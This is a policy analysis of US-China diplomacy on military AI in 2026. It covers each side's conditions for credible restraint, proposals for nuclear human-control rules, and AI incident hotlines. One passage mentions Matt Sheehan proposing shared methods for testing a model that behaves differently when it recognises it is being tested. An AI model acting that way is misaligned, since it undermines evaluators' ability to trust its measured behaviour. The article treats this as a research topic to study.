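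Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reported from the same event that Washington planned to make superintelligence a priority in its consultations with China in Shenzhen. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke that evening. In Phoenix's summary, he called for more cooperation on trade, technology and people-to-people exchanges, and did not mention the AI dialogue.

The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, so officials could say that an "exchange" took place within the month. But Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, which implies that the dialogue is separate from the meeting. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a separate session that gave a date, place or participants.

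In a separate channel, the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Their working group on that subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon announced the meeting, and China's Ministry of National Defense confirmed it when a reporter asked, saying that the officers had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and misjudgement. The ministry did not say that AI came up. Both governments acknowledged this meeting on a sensitive military subject, which makes it somewhat less likely that they held a full session of the AI dialogue that neither mentioned.

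A delay would not prove bad faith, because two months is a short time to choose delegations and agree on an agenda, especially when the two governments have not settled what to call the technology. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where either government could name a date for the dialogue or put the military promise in a readout.

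## What each side says would make it believe the other

Neither government has published a list of what would convince it that the other's restraint statements are sincere. Beijing comes closer, because Chinese diplomats have repeated much the same demands since 2021. The American conditions are scattered across officials' remarks and think tank papers. The officials mostly ask for openness, and the think tanks ask for more. Scholars in both countries have proposed specific steps that neither government has adopted.

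A promise is more believable when an insincere government would lose a lot by making it. Readers can therefore assess each condition by asking whether the other side could observe it, what a government would give up to meet it, how easily that government could reverse it, and whether anyone has met it in part.

### What Beijing officially asks for

Beijing's oldest demand of this kind, from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' December 2021 position paper, is that major powers should not use AI to seek "absolute military advantage". China's 2025 submission to the UN added that countries should not harm one another's "reasonable security interests" (合理安全利益).

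That November the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on arms control in twenty years. It accuses "a certain country" of seeking "absolute strategic superiority". Mokry (2025) writes in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that the country can only be the United States. The Global Times reporters Guo and Yu reproduce the Chinese sentence in *全面阐释政策实践,展现中方坚定决心,中国时隔20年再发军控白皮书*. It uses *youshi* (优势), which Chinese diplomats translate as "advantage" when they write about AI, so the English word "superiority" hides a connection with the AI papers.

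It would be hard to tell whether Washington had met this demand, because Beijing has not said how large an advantage must be to count as absolute. American officials could easily announce that they wanted only a sufficient advantage, but that would persuade nobody. Limiting missile defences would be more convincing but a much bigger concession, and the United States is moving the other way. Trump is building a larger missile defence, Golden Dome. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants limited nuclear options "that advantage us", according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An American could also make the same demand of China, whose latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as Lonergan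 points out.

Beijing also wants the strongest state to restrain itself first. It says this most plainly about nuclear weapons, asking in the white paper for "drastic and substantive" cuts by the countries with the largest arsenals. The difference in warhead numbers used to make this a strong argument. When the first Trump administration sought a three-way agreement with Russia and China, the United States had about 3,800 active warheads and China perhaps fewer than 300, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). China's arsenal has grown since.

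For AI, Beijing makes a vaguer version of the same request when it singles out "major powers" for restraint. But nobody can count military software, and the American lead in commercial models is now small. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Those scores do not measure military capability, but if the two countries are nearly level, a rule that the leader must go first would require almost as much of China as of the United States.

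Beijing's complaint about technology controls is much easier to test. In the white paper, it opposes "abusing the concept of national security and export control measures". The US Commerce Department publishes its rules, so Chinese officials would know at once if Washington eased them. Washington partly eased them in December 2025, when Trump allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but it tightened other rules in November 2026. Beijing has therefore seen that Washington can meet this condition, but also that it can change course quickly.

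Nearly every Chinese text mentions the UN. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, raised its role again on 15 June 2026, at the informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva. According to Fudan University's short summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), Shen called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and asked for prudence rather than a halt. Shen also asked for human control of weapons "at all times" and for an inclusive, consensus-based framework that involves every country, and said the UN should play "an appropriate role". The summary mentions neither absolute advantage nor export controls.

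Washington could meet much of this with little effort by attending meetings and voting for resolutions, as it did in 2024. But American officials reasonably object to the word "consensus", because it lets any one government block the result, and China could then praise the process without having to accept a rule. The UN route is also slow. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that the head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called for pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare in July 2026.

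Unlike its other conditions, Beijing seldom demands equal status outright. Analysts infer this condition from how Chinese officials write. The white paper "frames China as an equal to the United States", according to the Takshashila Institution's *Disarmament with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), an Indian reading of the text. Washington has largely granted this equality in practice by making AI agreements with Xi directly. American officials would give up little by continuing, although a president who did so might face criticism at home.

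| What Beijing wants | Could Beijing observe it? | Cost to the United States | Could Washington reverse it? | Met in part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pursuit of "absolute military advantage" | Hardly, without a definition | Very high if real, nothing if only verbal | Yes | No |
| The strongest state goes first | For warheads, but hardly for software | High | Slowly for dismantled warheads, quickly for software | Not for AI |
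| Looser technology controls | Yes | High, in American eyes | Yes, though chips already sold stay in China | Yes, then partly reversed |
| Work through the UN | Yes, in votes and attendance | Low | Yes | In 2024, but much less since |
| Equal status | Partly, in wording and protocol | Low, apart from domestic politics | Yes | Largely |

Beijing has been least specific about the conditions that would require the largest concessions from Washington, except for its condition on technology controls. That condition is therefore the best test on the Chinese list. But it would test American policy towards China in general rather than AI restraint, since the United States could sell China all the chips China wanted and still let machines make targeting decisions.

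### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese scholars have been more precise than their government, and they more often propose steps for both countries. In 2021 Zhu wanted Washington to close "loopholes" in its nuclear restraint, meaning the AI it was adding to aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons. He also suggested that the two governments set up an official dialogue and discuss documents they had already published, such as China's position paper and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. In their unofficial talks, researchers would exchange translations of official documents and explain the policies in them. Zhu also proposed that scholars from both countries work on a glossary of AI terms, modelled on an earlier one for nuclear security. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their parallel glossaries three years later.

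Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University has a longer list. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, offers eight recommendations, of which these are the most concrete:

- The two presidents would reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons, and officials would compare what each country means by it and does about it.
- Neither country would attack the AI in the other's nuclear command systems, for example by corrupting its data.
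- Neither would put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft, starting with a promise not to deploy such craft near Taiwan or in the South China Sea.
- Both would set up new hotlines for extreme emergencies, and a procedure for accidents involving uncrewed equipment, perhaps modelled on investigations of airliner crashes.
- Each would review the safety of its own nuclear forces and share whatever lessons it could discuss openly.

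Jiang also suggests that China talk to Pakistan about these dangers while the United States talks to India, and that the two countries make popular films about AI and nuclear weapons.

None of this requires Washington to sell chips or give up its lead. Jiang comes closest to a traditional Chinese demand when reporting that some Chinese experts think a policy of never using nuclear weapons first would relieve the time pressure that makes AI dangerous in a crisis. China has such a policy and the United States does not. Jiang admits that the recommendations "fall far short" of credible, verifiable assurances.

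The second recommendation shows why verification is so difficult. Nuclear command networks share some equipment with ordinary military and civilian networks. An American cyber unit can avoid China's nuclear equipment only if it knows which equipment that is, and the easiest way to find out would be for China to identify it. But that would give the United States a list of targets to attack if it ever broke its promise. Jiang recognises the problem of shared equipment, but proposes only that the two sides "explore" how to tell it apart.

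### What Washington asks for

Scott Bessent gave the clearest official version of the American condition when he proposed the incident channel in September 2026. He thought it "very important" that the two countries become less opaque to each other, and compared this to the handling of any other cross-border activity. He was asking both governments to be open about incidents, not weapons programmes. Lonergan also quotes him calling the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". A Chinese official could take that as recognition that both are ahead of every other country, or as a claim that China ranks behind the United States.

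American defence officials want to know more about China's armed forces, including their safety procedures for military AI, which one official complained in 2023 were unpublished. The Pentagon has also objected for years, in its annual reports on China, to how little Beijing reveals about its forces.

China could answer part of the complaint by publishing an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. It would specify which officials must review an autonomous weapon and what tests the weapon has to pass, and foreigners could read it as soon as it was published. It would not have to reveal what any weapon can do. Beijing could later withdraw the rule, but people would notice. However, publication would not prove that the PLA followed the rule.

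Americans also want to talk to the officers who would use the weapons. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI at the Pentagon before joining CSIS, has written about the PLA's reluctance to discuss the subject. CNAS (2026) recommended moving talks about AI in nuclear operations down to the working level, where specialists could deal with details. China would give up little by sending officers, and Americans could easily see whether they attended. China has partly met this condition, since its officers discussed crisis communication with their American counterparts in November 2026, but they do not appear to have joined the official talks on AI.

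The presence of Chinese officers at meetings might disappoint the Americans. In the white paper, China's State Council Information Office describes the command of Chinese nuclear forces as "highly centralized", with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission. That is reassuring about unauthorised launches, but it also means that an officer may be allowed to do little more than read out a statement.

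The same centralisation affects crisis lines. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about it. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who doubts that the existing military line is of much use. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days. An unanswered call is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but it would still be dangerous if an AI system had done something alarming and the other country had only minutes to decide whether it was under attack.

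Whether China answers the hotline is still one of the best tests on the American list. Both sides could try the line in calm times and count how often someone with some authority answered. Beijing risks almost nothing by answering then, so it would show little about China's intentions. Answering during a crisis would show more, because China's leaders would have had to give up some control over what their officers say.

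The broadest American condition is that China's actions match its words. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) takes the White House's phrase "fairness and reciprocity" as a clear sign that Washington will support "strategic stability" only as long as it serves American interests. Harding wants Washington to hold China accountable for any commitment it fails to keep, and finds it ironic that Beijing asks both countries to "honor our words". His reasons include industrial espionage, fentanyl exports, the seizure of islands and the smuggling of American chips.

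Many Americans remember a closer precedent, the September 2015 agreement between Xi and Barack Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. Three years later, American officials said China was violating it. Violations of an AI pledge would be harder to document, because a stolen design may turn up in a competitor's product, while a drone that ignored its operator over the South China Sea might leave no evidence that foreigners could examine.

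| What Washington wants | Could Washington observe it? | Cost to China | Could Beijing reverse it? | Met in part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules on autonomous weapons | Yes | Low | Yes, but not quietly | Only general principles |
| Disclosure of tests and reviews | The procedures, but hardly the practice | Low for procedures, high for results | No, once others have the information | No known case |
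| PLA officers at AI talks | Yes | Low | Yes | In talks on crises, but apparently not on AI |
| Crisis lines that someone answers | Yes | Low in calm times, higher in a crisis | Yes | Unevenly |
| Conduct that matches words | Only over years | Depends on the promise | Yes | The two sides disagree |

### Openness in exchange for policy

Most of the American conditions are requests for information or contact, while most of the Chinese ones are requests for changes in US policy. The two governments had a similar exchange in July 2021, before they had made most of their AI statements. Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, went to China to propose "guardrails" to keep competition from turning into conflict. Chinese officials responded with two lists of grievances and three "bottom lines", as Zhu recalled that December.

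A weaker armed force has good reason to fear openness. Suppose a Chinese drone recognises American vehicles well in clear weather but mistakes them for lorries in fog. If China published the test results to show how carefully it had tested the drone, American commanders would learn to move in fog. Revealing one weakness does less harm to a country with many other weapons than to a country that relies on a few. PLA specialists who thought in the early 2020s that their forces were behind would therefore have expected mutual openness to hurt China more than the United States.

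Military weakness could explain why Beijing keeps test results and the location of equipment secret, and the Pentagon does not publish these either. But it is a poor explanation for Beijing's refusal to publish even the name of the office that must approve a weapon, or a rule that operators need training. Better explanations are habit, the party's general preference for secrecy, and a wish not to give foreigners a standard by which to criticise the PLA.

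Beijing can reply that it is already open about what matters. China's State Council Information Office says that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is the best example. It also says that China notifies other countries of some missile launches. An American planner would answer that leaders can abandon a policy overnight and still have the missiles, which take years to build. Mokry expects Beijing to keep combining limited openness with strict secrecy about what its forces can do, and notes that China's white paper on arms control avoids Western demands for information about its growing nuclear arsenal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* argues that the drafters try hard to reconcile that growth with their picture of China as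 a responsible power.

The two sides disagree about what counts as evidence. China gives more weight to intentions, so it sees American chip controls as highly relevant to AI safety, because they show what Washington wants for China. The United States gives more weight to capabilities, so it treats the controls as a separate matter of trade and security, and a Chinese request to ease them looks like an attempt to win a concession in return for talks that both countries need. Each view also suits the government that holds it, since China has more to hide about its forces and the United States has more restrictions to defend.

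They also risk giving up different things. If China shared the results of a weapons test in return for a looser American rule, it could not take them back once the Pentagon had read them, but Washington could tighten the rule again the next month. American officials have a similar worry, because chips that have reached a Chinese data centre will keep working whatever the Commerce Department decides later.

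The contrast is only partial. American critics such as Harding also judge China by policies unrelated to AI, and Beijing's request for human control over weapons directly concerns AI restraint. Americans have made their restraint depend on Chinese conduct too. According to Zhu, Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines the authority to kill, but might have to reconsider if rivals such as China and Russia were more willing to do so. Under that condition, the Pentagon's decision would depend more on what it believes about Chinese weapons than on what China has built, so Chinese secrecy could lead the United States to abandon the restraint Beijing says it wants.

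### The Brookings proposals of September 2026

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* looks for steps both governments could accept. Melanie Sisson wrote the American half and Jiang Tianjiao the Chinese half, and the paper appeared about two weeks before Xi's state visit. Baptista and Chen summarise both halves.

Sisson's main proposal is that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, and that protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

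Under these proposals, each country would promise the same thing, which avoids the usual exchange of openness for policy. The proposals are also modest, since a person could still order an attack on the other side's nuclear command systems without breaking Sisson's rule. Jiang had gone further in May, when he suggested that neither side attack the AI in those systems at all. Sisson's narrower rule is easier for a cyber command to accept, but it would reassure a leader less if that leader had just lost contact with the country's missiles and did not care whether a person or a program was responsible.

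Neither government could observe whether the other was keeping the rule, because an intrusion that an officer ordered looks much the same on the victim's computers as one that a program started on its own. The promise might still help in a crisis if the victim believed it. An attack without apparent purpose would then be more likely to be a malfunction, and the victim would have reason to call the other government before retaliating.

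The call is the most useful part of the plan. According to Jiang, one government could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The first two claims would be hard to believe, because a deliberate attacker would also make them. The caller would have to back them up by stopping the system or explaining how the other side could block it. The third claim asserts less and fits the Chinese political system better. Leaders in Beijing could approve the sentence "we are investigating" in advance and let a duty officer say it within minutes, without waiting for the consultations Freeman describes.

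The shared definition would be the hardest part to agree on, since even the Brookings and Tsinghua teams still publish separate ones. Compromise wording could also hide the disagreement that Jiang wants to remove. The two sides would find it easier to agree on a few cases, such as whether an officer who approves a target in two seconds has controlled the strike.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the paper. Even finding the right offices to negotiate it would take some effort. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles, while in Washington the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it.

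### Lonergan's case for confidence-building measures

Writing in November 2026, Lonergan considers how what the two governments have already agreed could be useful. She observes that both see a trade-off between the military advantages of AI, from better intelligence to faster targeting, and the danger it could pose in a crisis between nuclear powers. Neither will give up those advantages to avoid the danger. A confidence-building measure would not require them to, because it leaves their programmes alone and is meant only to reduce the chance that one side misunderstands the other.

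The obvious precedents come from the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they signed an agreement to keep their warships and aircraft from causing accidents at sea. Neither arrangement required them to trust each other or stop building weapons. An American captain who saw a Soviet ship give the agreed signal learned something useful even if he thought the Soviet Union intended to dominate the world.

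Lonergan acknowledges that the dialogue and the incident channel would lack enforcement and verification, and would not slow either country's AI development or alter the balance between them. She also expects the state of the relationship and the nature of AI to create difficulties that the Cold War did not. For example, Beijing considers AI a danger to the party's hold on power as well as to international security. A Chinese official might therefore think the incident channel should cover a foreign chatbot that spreads forbidden political material, but an American official would almost certainly refuse to discuss it.

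Her argument is sound, and it explains why the two governments could agree on a channel while disagreeing about nearly everything else. But such measures are weak evidence because they are easy to accept. Even a government that intended to break all its promises about AI would want to know when the other side's system had malfunctioned. If Beijing uses the channel, Washington will learn that China wants to avoid an accidental war, which most American analysts already believe, but little about how many autonomous weapons China plans to build.

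Few such measures have succeeded, according to a CNAS (2024) report on autonomous and uncrewed systems. CNAS saw more promise in measures that both sides can verify and that build on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft. For example, if two uncrewed boats must keep a certain distance apart, both navies can measure that distance without inspecting the software. A boat that repeatedly came too close would be evidence of a fault or a broken promise.

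Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, model their proposed dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which Chinese and American officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They conclude that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But a government can easily break them off. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until April 2024. An AI channel that closed whenever the two countries quarrelled would be unavailable when they most needed it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, therefore want Washington and Beijing to develop a "habit of talking" before an emergency.

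At a Brookings event in October 2026, several specialists recommended starting even smaller. According to China Daily, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", in which each side would begin with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. This would partly address the Chinese fear of exposure, because Beijing could decide what to reveal and see how the Americans used it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment preferred technical subjects, such as how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Engineers could exchange these testing methods without describing any weapon. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, did not think arms control was the right framework yet, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that negotiators would need.

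There is some evidence that the two countries have common ground on civilian AI safety. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages, excluding international declarations to focus on what each country says at home. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users how AI systems work. The documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked the American order that supplied many of the quotations. Support for informing users also does not make either country's military more willing to share information with the other.

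Several proposals for the armed forces start with nuclear weapons. Perry World House thinks there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than elsewhere in either field, and it has begun a project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might accept. The wider outlook is poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. But a promise to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons requires no one to count warheads or reveal their locations, and it protects each leader's own authority. France and Britain have already issued statements similar to Biden and Xi's, according to Breaking Defense (2025), so Russia is the most important government left to persuade.
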